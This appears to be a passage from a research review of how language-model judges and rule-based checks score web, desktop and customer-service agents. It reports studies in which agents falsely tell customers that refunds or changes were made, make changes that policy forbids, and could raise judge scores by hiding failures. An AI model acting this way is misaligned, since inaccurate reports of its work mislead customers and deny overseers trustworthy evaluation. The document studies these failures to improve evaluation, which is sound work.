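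Other errors came from careless reading. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found it, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge said it had bought the cereal. In a task about driving time in Pittsburgh, the agent found the answer but told the user that the task was impossible. The judge still accepted the run because the answer had appeared on the screen.

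### Rules that reject real successes

The benchmarks' own rules accepted few failed runs, but they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The rule marked this wrong because it required the answer to be exactly "Acadia National Park".

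A rule like this is too narrow because it tests one way of writing the answer, when the user only needs the right park. But a looser rule can accept answers that should fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that some WebArena rules only check whether the right answer appears somewhere in the reply, so an agent could pass by listing everything on the site. The paper also describes a case where WebArena's language-model judge accepted a wrong answer to a question about travel time. The correct answer was 63 minutes.

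*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures, 93 of them from AgentRewardBench. Two language models reviewed every run, and people reviewed 104, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task. In another seven (4.7%), the task was impossible, for example because a search engine no longer worked.

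This is compatible with the much larger figure of 44%, which is a share of successes. By the same calculation as above, the rules in AgentRewardBench rejected about 909 runs, of which about 130 (14%) were successes.

A rule's accuracy seems to depend on how it gets its information. Dong and colleagues found that rules wrongly rejected five successes among 23 WebArena runs because of how they matched the text of answers. They found no such errors among 24 WorkArena runs, where programs check records in ServiceNow. But checks of a system's state can also be too narrow. On OSWorld, which tests agents that use a desktop computer, such checks rejected valid solutions in 8 of 57 runs because the agent had solved the task in an unexpected way.

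Carefully built checks of an application's state can do better than a language-model judge. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such checks agreed with people on 113 of 120 desktop tasks, while a judge agreed on 95. The judge had to infer the result from partial evidence, but the checks could read the exact state.

The experts' labels are also disputed. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the experts had labelled successful and considered eight of them failures under their own guidelines. If they are right, some of the rules' apparent mistakes were correct rejections.

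One sensible compromise is to have people review the rejected runs. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), reviewers changed a failure to a success only if they could show that the agent had met the requirements. They preferred evidence from the environment and did not accept claims based only on the agent's memory. The researchers kept both the original and corrected scores, so readers can see how much the rules affected the result. Because people review only the rejected runs, this approach does not catch failures that the rules accepted.

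### WebJudge

Writing rules for live websites is especially hard because the pages keep changing. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, had people label runs by six agents on 300 tasks across 136 live sites, and built a judge called WebJudge to automate the work. Suppose the task is to find a restaurant in Boston with at least four stars. WebJudge works in three steps:

1. It lists the key points of the task, here the location and the rating.
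2. It describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a cut-off.
3. It reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final response, both because some agents don't give one and because Xue and colleagues found that false claims in final responses often misled an earlier judge, from the WebVoyager benchmark. When both judges used OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs and WebVoyager's judge on 78.7%. The final response may not explain the whole difference, because WebVoyager's judge also received no list of actions and far more screenshots at once.

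Success rates based on WebJudge's verdicts differed from those based on people's verdicts by only 3.8 percentage points on average, although about 14% of WebJudge's verdicts were wrong. The difference was smaller because accepted failures and rejected successes partly cancel out. In *StructAgent* (2026), for example, a judge modelled on WebJudge accepted 7 failures and rejected 14 successes among 150 runs. These 21 errors made its success rate too low by only 7 runs, or 4.7 percentage points.

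The average also hides differences between agents. WebJudge estimated a 30.0% success rate for the agent SeeAct, close to the 30.7% from human raters, but estimated 47.3% for Claude Computer Use 3.7, compared with 56.3% from human raters.

Xue and colleagues also tested WebJudge on AgentRewardBench. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0%, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier judge. But it rejected so many successful runs that its estimated success rates were off by 10.5 points on average, slightly worse than the benchmarks' own rules (9.8). A developer selecting good runs for training might still prefer WebJudge, because training on a failed run does more harm than discarding a successful one.

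### Error rates in 2026

Stronger models accept fewer failed runs, but some also reject more successful ones. Rosset and colleagues tested this on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. They ran WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge with the judges' original models and with the newer GPT-5.2, and compared them with their own judge, the Universal Verifier.

| Judge and model | Set 1: failures accepted | Set 1: successes rejected | Set 2: failures accepted | Set 2: successes rejected |
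|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria before it receives the run, so the agent's actions cannot influence them. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them priority over the agent's claims. Its false positive rate of 8% on the second set is probably more reliable than its rate on the first, which the researchers used during development. Even this judge rejected almost a third of the successful runs.

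The second set used the same collection of tasks as Xue and colleagues, yet WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people on only 64% of runs. The agent and the people who labelled its runs were different, and either change could have caused the drop.

A broader test covers newer models. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, had 27 models judge 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers. The judges read all the agent's actions and reasoning and saw the last five screenshots. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The researchers also put together a hard set of 284 runs, mostly ones on which the first three people had disagreed. These are six of the judges:

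| Judge | Recall of successes | False positive rate | Recall, hard set | False positive rate, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 11.1% | 69.8% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 12.2% | 66.3% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 13.8% | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 19.7% | 90.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 31.0% | 90.7% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 53.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |

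The best judges are much better than GPT-4o, but they still accept about one in nine failed runs. Sun and colleagues chose the runs in the hard set for their difficulty, so the rates on it are not typical, but they do show how judges perform when a failed run looks like a success. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 69.7% of the hard set. Because 70% of these runs were failures, a judge that rejected every run would score about the same.

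In two-thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task. A majority vote of the best three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best one alone, because the judges tended to get the same runs wrong. Running a judge again on the same input changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts.

GPT-4o's false positive rate was 31% here but 13% on AgentRewardBench. The prompts, agents and tasks all differed. A judge has no single error rate that a developer can apply to a new agent.

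### Correcting a judged success rate

Suppose an agent succeeds on 300 of 1,000 tasks. (This example and the next use invented numbers.) If the judge has a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.30, it accepts 255 of the 300 successes and 210 of the 700 failures. The measured success rate is then 46.5%, which is 1.55 times the true rate of 30%.

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, this can be corrected:

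> observed = recall × true + FPR × (1 − true)
>
> true = (observed − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

Here the second line gives (0.465 − 0.30) / (0.85 − 0.30) = 0.165 / 0.55, or 30%. This formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long familiar in epidemiology. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval, which is necessary because the developer estimates recall and FPR from a limited number of human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction and its uncertainty in large samples. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle customers' transactions, argues that developers should use a judge's measured error rate to correct their results, not just report it alongside them.

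The correction is fragile when recall and FPR are close, because it magnifies errors in the observed rate. In the example, a one-point error in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by 1.8 points (1 / 0.55). With a recall of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.50, the same error would change it by ten points. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) therefore recommends reporting the difference between recall and FPR, with its uncertainty, for each model.

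Comparing agents is harder. Suppose two agents both succeed on 30% of tasks. The judge's recall is 0.85 for both, but its FPR is 0.20 for agent A and 0.45 for agent B, perhaps because B's failures look more convincing. A developer who measures the judge on both agents' pooled runs finds an FPR of 0.325.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 30% | 30% |
| Rate the judge reports | 39.5% | 57% |
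| After the pooled correction | 13.3% | 46.7% |
| After a separate correction for each agent | 30% | 30% |

The pooled correction widens the false gap between the agents from 17.5 points to 33.3. It also can't change the agents' ranking, because it subtracts the same number from both rates and divides both by the same number. Only a correction that uses separate error rates for each agent shows that they are equally good.

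On WebArena, the GPT-4o judge reversed the order in which Lù and colleagues' experts ranked two agents. The experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen agent 33.3%, while the judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%. The judge must have accepted at least 15 of the Qwen agent's 52 failures and at least 6 of the GPT-4o agent's 45. Self-preference can't explain the reversal, because the judge overrated the Qwen agent by 19.3 points and the agent that used its own model by only 7.7. The benchmark's rules also put the Qwen agent ahead, by 29.5% to 25.6%.

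Fiedler found an even more misleading case outside agents, with answers to biology questions. For one judge, recall minus false positive rate was 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5. Using a shared correction for both models produced a confident comparison that favoured the wrong one.

Hiding the agents' names from the judge does not solve the problem, because different agents produce different kinds of runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that a pooled correction can therefore fail even if the judge treats identical runs identically. The paper cites, but did not repeat, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which three judges' recall fell from 84–88% on the shortest third of runs to 18–48% on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long runs also differ in other ways.

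A developer could try to measure the judge's errors separately for each kind of run, but this takes many human labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 kinds by length, type of task and number of tool calls, 600 labels provided enough examples to cover only 21% of the runs being evaluated. Even 4,800 labels covered only about 80%.

They recommend having people check a random sample of each agent's runs instead. Suppose the judge accepts 57% of agent B's 1,000 runs, and people check a random 200 of them. The judge accepted 114 of those 200 (57%), but the people accept only 60 (30%). The judge's rate on the sample was 27 points too high, so the developer subtracts 27 points from its rate on all 1,000 runs and gets 30%. This method doesn't assume that the judge makes the same errors on every agent, but a small sample leaves a wide margin of error.

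Ameur and colleagues compared the two approaches in a partly simulated test with four agents. The pooled correction's average error was as high as 24.5 points for one agent, and it never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random checks, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent, although single estimates were still off by about two points. It may be impossible to rank two agents that are closer than that, so Ameur and colleagues suggest reporting a range of possible ranks in such cases.

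## False success: customer-service and app agents that say the task is done

Judges in AgentRewardBench often accepted a failed run because the agent wrote that it had succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies this problem in agents that serve customers or operate everyday apps. A false success is a run in which the agent says it completed the task, but the task failed according to the state check. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of this, and the customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive.

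### How often it happens

Most of the data come from τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk. A language model plays the customer, and the agent follows a written policy while it looks up and changes records in a database. To succeed, a run must leave the database in the correct state. In the airline and retail domains, the agent must also tell the customer certain facts, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). Advani used 9,876 public runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 1,730 had failed.

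Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" and "has been" counted as claims of completion, while phrases such as "I cannot", or an offer to transfer the customer to a person, counted as admissions of failure. A run was a false success if its last message only claimed completion, an honest failure if it only admitted failure, and ambiguous if it did both or neither. People who checked 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them (kappa 0.86), but the sample contained no ambiguous runs.

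| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes (share of failures) | Honest failures | Ambiguous | False successes (share of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% | 6% |

False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of those by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. It tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

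In telecom, unlike the other domains, the simulated customer also has tools and can change the shared environment, which Barres and Dong (2025) call dual control in *τ²-Bench*. Advani suggests that false claims are rarer when someone else can check the result. This is plausible, but telecom is the only dual-control domain, and its 3% amounts to 15 runs. The gap is too large for the labels to explain, since counting every ambiguous telecom failure as a false success would raise the share only to 21%. But the kind of task could explain the gap just as well as dual control does.

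The second benchmark, AppWorld, tests agents on simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Some of these agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%).

Advani selected these runs, leaving out two of the four agent designs because they never recorded a failure, as well as runs that stopped without recording anything. If those unfinished runs by the remaining two designs also count as failures, the share drops to about 49%. The models were also old, the best known being GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. Still, about 71% of the successes these two designs recorded were false, so the record was of little use.

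Newer models also claim successes they did not achieve, at least under pressure. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 requests, each with the record of a tool call that had visibly failed, such as a crashed test run. A human rater marked claims that the evidence did not support. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed an unsupported success in 34% of its replies and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25%. The three models tested first, including these two, made such claims mostly when a request forced them to choose an answer or asked them to hide the failure, and almost never when the request was neutral. When the prompt required separate entries for status, evidence, limitation and next action, the rates fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

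### True reports of wrong actions

Advani labels a τ²-bench run a false success if the task failed and the agent claimed to have completed something. The labeling doesn't check whether the claimed action took place, so a run can count as a false success even if the agent did the wrong thing and truthfully reported it.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a τ²-bench run in which a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The policy forbids the cancellation, but the agent cancels anyway, so the run fails the state check. If the agent ends with "Your reservation has been cancelled", Advani's method labels this a false success, although the agent's report is true. Im ran agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on airline tasks without extra safeguards, and in 58 of 300 runs they changed the database when they should have left it alone.

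Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed failed runs to check whether the agent had made a change that made the required state unreachable. On τ²-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4.1 had done so in 63% of 60 failures. On retail tasks in the older τ-bench, a small Llama model had done so in only 2%, because it usually gave up before making such a change. The share of false successes that are true reports of wrong actions probably varies just as much between agents. Nobody has measured that share for Advani's 616 cases. A wrong change can also lead to a false report, for example if the agent changes the wrong item but tells the customer it changed the right one.

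Some of the runs counted as failures may have been acceptable. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that in seven of the 50 airline tasks, the policy allows more than one reasonable action but the state check accepts only one. For instance, the policy forbids changes to basic economy flights and allows cabin upgrades, but does not specify whether an agent may upgrade a ticket first and then change the flight. A later version of the benchmark, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 tasks, including all seven.

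In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 112 τ²-bench runs and disagreed with the official result in 11 cases. In eight of these, the benchmark's check had marked a successful run as a failure. One agent left the database in exactly the right state but failed because its reply did not contain the number 1628, the expected cost of the customer's other flights. That figure wrongly included flights the customer was cancelling. The agent had given the correct total, $708.

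Im's higher estimate is that about a quarter of the runs that failed the state check had handled the customer's request correctly. It comes from 120 runs that Im and a colleague labelled without seeing the check's results, with the labels weighted to represent all 2,160 runs in the experiment.

Advani's airline and retail figures therefore mix false reports with true reports of wrong actions and reports from some runs that deserved to pass. They also leave out false reports from runs that passed, including runs that reached the right state by breaking procedure. To separate these groups, someone has to check each claim against the record, as researchers have done for coding agents.

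### What the judges could tell apart

For the main test of judges, Advani used about 300 τ²-bench runs, split almost evenly between false successes, true successes and honest failures. Five models judged whether the agent had completed the task and stated their confidence from 0 to 1. Advani turned each answer into a failure score, so "completed" with a confidence of 0.9 became 0.1. These AUROC figures show how well the scores separated false successes from true ones:

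| What the judge was given | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Run without the closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Full run with a checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Run without any of the agent's text | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
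| Full run, to be judged turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
| Full run with the task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | not tested | not tested |

No figure exceeds 0.65. With about 100 runs in each group, a judge that guesses will usually score between 0.42 and 0.58. Only four of the 28 figures lie outside that range, and all four belong to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The task specification listed the actions the agent should have taken, so a judge could compare them with the tool calls in the run. Adding it to full runs raised Sonnet's score slightly, from 0.576 to 0.632. GPT-4o improved by a similar amount, and Llama did not improve. These judges therefore lacked some useful information, but used it poorly when given it. Advani concludes that they did not lack information, but bases this on comparing Sonnet's 0.632 with 0.640, its score on runs without the closing message.

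Advani then compared false successes with honest failures. The agent had failed in both cases, so a good judge should give both a high failure score. For all 25 combinations of judge and ordinary prompt, AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning that the honest failure got the higher failure score in 70% to 82% of pairs. The judges wrongly treated failure as less likely when the agent did not admit it. If a developer ranked or trained agents with such a judge, an agent could improve its score just by hiding its failures.

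Advani also reports that judges did badly on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but that test shows much less. It again compared false successes with honest failures, so the right answer was "not completed" for all 200 runs. A judge that gave that answer every time with the same confidence would have been right on every run but scored only 0.5. The judges also saw only the names of the calls, such as "GET_amazon_cart", not what the apps returned.

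### Does confident wording mislead judges?

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of success. Three judges' failure scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs that ended with a claim of completion than for runs that ended with an admission of failure. Wording is a reasonable cue when an agent says it cannot do the task, because the agent is usually right. It does not help to separate true successes from false ones, because both often end with a claim of completion. A judge that relied mainly on wording would score close to 0.5 on that comparison, as most of these judges did.

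However, the closing message cannot be the whole explanation. Removing it raised AUROC by 0.06 for Sonnet and 0.08 for o3-mini, but made little difference to the other three judges. Even when judges saw none of the agent's own text, they gave honest failures higher failure scores than false successes, so they must have found other cues in the customer's messages or the tool calls. For example, an agent that honestly gives up may have changed nothing in the database, while a false success may contain a change that looks right but is wrong.

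*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used a randomised experiment to test whether a coding agent's closing message affects judges' verdicts. Three language models judged whether a patch, a proposed change to a program's code, had fixed a software problem. They saw the patch alone, with the agent's own final message, or with the same agent's message about a different problem. Adding the agent's own message changed the share of failed patches that the judges accepted by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. The largest increase within any of the 95% confidence intervals was 3.5 points.

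This is better evidence than a comparison of runs that happen to end differently, but it comes from another kind of task. The judges saw the whole patch they were assessing. A judge of a customer-service agent has to work out the state of a database from scattered tool results, so it may rely more on the agent's account.

### A classifier that counts words

Advani also trained simple classifiers to tell false successes from true ones. One uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to classify a run by how often words and pairs of words occur in it. It takes about a millisecond per run. On tasks not seen in training, its AUROC was 0.83, the same as that of a much larger neural network.

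Suppose a company has people review 10% of its runs. According to Advani, the 10% that the classifier ranks as most suspicious contain 72% of the false successes, compared with only 13% for Sonnet's top 10%. Half of the classifier's flags are false alarms.

These two percentages come from test runs with different shares of false successes. The published recall and precision imply a share of about 7% in the classifier's runs and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs would find only about 22% of the false successes. Correcting for this difference hardly changes the result, though. If Sonnet's error rates stayed the same, it would find about 14% of the false successes at the classifier's 7% share.

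The classifier also benefited from the uneven mix of domains. Telecom supplied 44% of the true successes but only 2% of the false ones. A rule that ranked every airline and retail run as more likely to be a false success than every telecom run would have an AUROC of 0.71 on the full data, without looking at what any agent did. Advani also reports a score of 0.83 for the classifier on what seem to be the judges' test runs, which were spread more evenly over the domains, but does not say whether it was trained on any of them.

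The other advantage came from the labels. Advani selected as false successes only runs that contain a phrase claiming completion and none admitting failure. The true successes could have any wording, and in some of them the right action was to refuse. A classifier can therefore score somewhat higher just by recognising a claim of completion. Advani tested for this by removing the 30 most important words and phrases, which lowered AUROC by only 0.001, and by removing the closing message, which lowered it from 0.932 to 0.924. Both tests used random splits, so the same tasks could appear in training and testing. They show that the classifier does not depend on a few phrases, but they do not show that it detects whether the claimed action happened.

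Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, lost the advantage from telecom. They scored 0.66 to 0.70, slightly above Sonnet's best score of 0.64, which required no training examples. With 100 labelled runs of each class from the new domain, the simplest classifier rose to 0.83, but the XGBoost one fell to 0.54.

Naagarajan and Streif found a similar weakness in another text-based detector, which measured how far a run's text was from that of known successes. Its AUROC was 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.55 when an open model did. In their main set of runs, the number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.72, because failing runs tended to be longer.

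On AppWorld, Advani's XGBoost classifier scored 0.95 at separating false successes from honest failures, using only the sequence of calls. But the agent's own record of "success" or "fail" already separates them.

A trained classifier can still choose runs for review with little compute in a service that changes little. To train it, the developer needs a state check or human reviewers to label at least some of that service's runs. A judge doesn't need these labels, which is often why developers use one.

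### Newer judges

Two smaller tests on τ-bench also found judges close to chance. Naagarajan and Streif had the open model Mistral-Small-24B judge 660 runs, of which 64 had succeeded. It called 99% of the 660 runs failures, and ranking the runs by its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.43. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.485 to 0.535 for three judges, including one based on G-Eval, but on only 62 runs.

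Stronger models do better. Li had four newer judges read the policy and the full record of 1,240 τ-bench conversations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, with rates of 25% and 28% for the two kinds of error. For a yes/no verdict, AUROC is the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected, so Opus scores about 0.74. Bodhwani and colleagues report a similar figure, 0.72, for a judge of customer-service agents. Both figures are above Advani's ceiling of 0.65, but Li's failures also included some that the agent reported honestly, which are easier to recognise.

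Of the other judges in Li's test, GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7%, but it also rejected 79% of the successful ones. One reason was a policy rule that an agent should not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. All of Claude's conversations broke this rule, which the state check doesn't test for. The rule appeared in 32% of GPT-6 Sol's explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations. On retail tasks, GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude, although Claude scored 9 points higher on the state check.

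In the prompt, Li asked whether the agent had followed the policy as well as whether it had solved the problem. GPT-6 Sol's objection was therefore partly justified, but its verdict was a poor measure of whether the customer got the right result.

Im's experiment shows the same change from lenient judges to strict ones. GPT-4.1-mini passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the state check had failed. It was also very consistent, giving the same verdict twice on 98.2% of all runs. Im then gave three models the full records of the 120 runs with human labels. In 11 of these, the agent had made a change to the database that it should not have made, and 55 were correct in every respect:

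| Judge | Policy in the prompt? | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0 | 40 |

Without the policy, a judge cannot reliably tell that a cancellation was forbidden, so some of these errors are understandable. But giving judges the policy did not help the two weaker models, and it made GPT-5.6 Sol reject most of the correct runs.

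Im compared the judges with a rule that uses no language model. The rule checks whether the task required a change to the database and whether the agent made one, and it passes the run if both are true or both are false. It caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed two of the 55 correct runs. Over all the labelled runs, its verdicts matched people's labels for task success 77% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, a difference that could be due to chance.

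The rule works only if someone has specified in advance which requests should lead to a change. It also doesn't check whether the change was correct. It passed all 25 labelled runs in which the task called for a change and the agent made one with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

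## What a judge can see: the final reply or every step

Advani's judges could hardly tell false successes from true ones, whichever parts of the run they saw. But real successes and failures differ in many ways, so it is hard to know what a judge was reacting to. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, avoided this problem by taking correct runs and adding one fault to each.

### A support desk with known faults

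The runs come from a simulated support desk that handles refund requests for an online shop. The agent has seven tools, which let it look up the customer, the order and the refund policy, check whether the order is eligible, issue a refund, escalate the case and reply. A written procedure requires it to check eligibility before paying, refund exactly the authorised amount and tell the customer only what the records support.

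A fixed script, not a language model, plays the agent and handles every request correctly. A program then makes one change to a copy of a run and replays it, so the tools respond to the changed run as they normally would. There are 100 correct runs and 50 runs with each of six faults, 400 in total. Nobody has to label the runs, because the faults and their locations are known from the changes the program made.

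| Fault | What the program changes | Right refund or escalation? | Does the reply change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | Yes | No |
| Invented product code | Requests the policy for a product that does not exist | Yes | No |
| Skipped check | Issues the refund without checking eligibility | Only if a full refund is due | No |
| Wrong amount | Refunds the full price despite a restocking fee | No | No |
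| Early stop | Stops before any refund or escalation and promises to get back to the customer | No | Yes |
| Invented promise | Adds a sentence to the reply that nothing in the records supports | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a customer returns an order that cost €120 and is entitled to a full refund. In the correct run, the script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the policy and checks eligibility. The check authorises €120, so the script refunds that amount and tells the customer. In the faulty copy, the eligibility check is missing, but the refund tool doesn't require one, so the customer still receives €120 and an identical reply.

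The missing check matters because an agent that skips it may also pay customers who are not entitled to a refund. But a judge that sees only the request and the reply cannot tell the two runs apart, because its input is the same for both.

### Recall without detection

The main judge was Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. When it saw only the request and the reply, it flagged 34% of the runs with a wrong tool or an invented product code, 74% of those with a skipped check and 76% of those with a wrong amount. None of these faults changes the reply, so the judge cannot have detected any of them, although its flag rates look like those of a mediocre but useful judge.

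Mohammadi exposes this by comparing each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

> paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

A judge scores 1 if it flags every faulty run and none of the originals, and 0 if its verdicts don't depend on the fault. When the fault was a wrong tool, the judge flagged 17 of 50 faulty runs and the same 17 originals, so it scored 0. When the fault was an early stop, it flagged all 50 faulty runs and 17 originals, so it scored 0.66.

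Recall still varied between faults that the judge couldn't see, because the judge flagged some types of request more often than others even when the run was correct. It flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct runs in which the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Skipped checks and wrong amounts occur only where a refund is due, so the judge would have flagged many of those runs even without the fault.

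Mohammadi later repeated the test with the same model, prompt and judge input on a newer version of the software that runs the model. Recall on the four faults dropped from 34–76% to 20–26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

Separating the faults by their consequences doesn't solve the problem, because the flag rates overstate how well the reply-only judge finds the faults that matter most. It flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation and 45% of the others, but its paired discrimination was only 0.39 for the first group and 0.05 for the second. All of that discrimination came from early stops and invented promises, the two faults that change the reply.

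### Checking every step

Mohammadi then gave the full trajectory to the same model and to a smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, and told both to check each step against the procedure. A positive here is a faulty run.

| Judge | Recall | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, reply only | 61.3% | 33 of 100 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, every step | 85.7% | 0 of 100 | 0.829 |
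| Llama 3.1 8B, every step | 99.0% | 100 of 100 | −0.012 |

The 8B judge has the highest recall only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, and seeing every step doesn't help a judge that flags nearly everything.

For the reply-only judge, subtracting the second column from the first gives 0.283, well above the paired figure of 0.163. The simple subtraction compares the faulty runs with all the correct ones, but a large share of the faulty runs involve refunds, where this judge raises many false alarms. Pairing compares each faulty run with its own original. (It leaves out 49 faulty runs whose originals the judges had not seen.)

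The step-checking judge flagged every run with one of the four faults that leave the reply unchanged. It also caught 48 of the 50 early stops. Almost all the faults it missed were invented promises.

### Invented promises

The program chose each invented promise to the customer from four sentences: a replacement was on its way, the agent had cancelled a subscription, the account had received a €10 voucher, or a courier would collect the item the next day. In the first three, the agent falsely claims that something has already been done, which is the kind of false report an agent's user would most want a judge to catch.

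The step-checking judge caught only nine of the 50. It flagged the voucher all eight times it appeared, but the other three sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". No tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge rated all six steps correct and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

The judge's prompt included the rule that the agent may assert only what the records support, and it listed unsupported claims as a possible fault. A keyword search found that 39 of the judge's 41 explanations for passing these runs mentioned the reply. Eleven mentioned the invented content and accepted it. The judge had the evidence, but it apparently checked whether the agent had followed the procedure rather than whether each sentence in the reply was true.

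The two judges were almost equally able to tell the invented promises from the originals, with paired discrimination of 0.16 for the reply-only judge and 0.18 for the step-checking judge. Recall alone would favor the reply-only judge, which flagged 50% of the invented promises compared with 18%, but it also flagged 34% of the originals. The result comes from one small model and four sentences, and the voucher example shows how much the wording can matter.

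### What the judge sees and what it is asked

The reply-only and step-checking judges had different instructions as well as different evidence. To separate the two, Mohammadi ran all four combinations on the newer software:

| What the judge saw | What it had to judge | Correct runs flagged | Paired discrimination, reply unchanged | Paired discrimination, invented promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
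| Reply | The reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Reply | Each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Every step | The reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Every step | Each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.18 |

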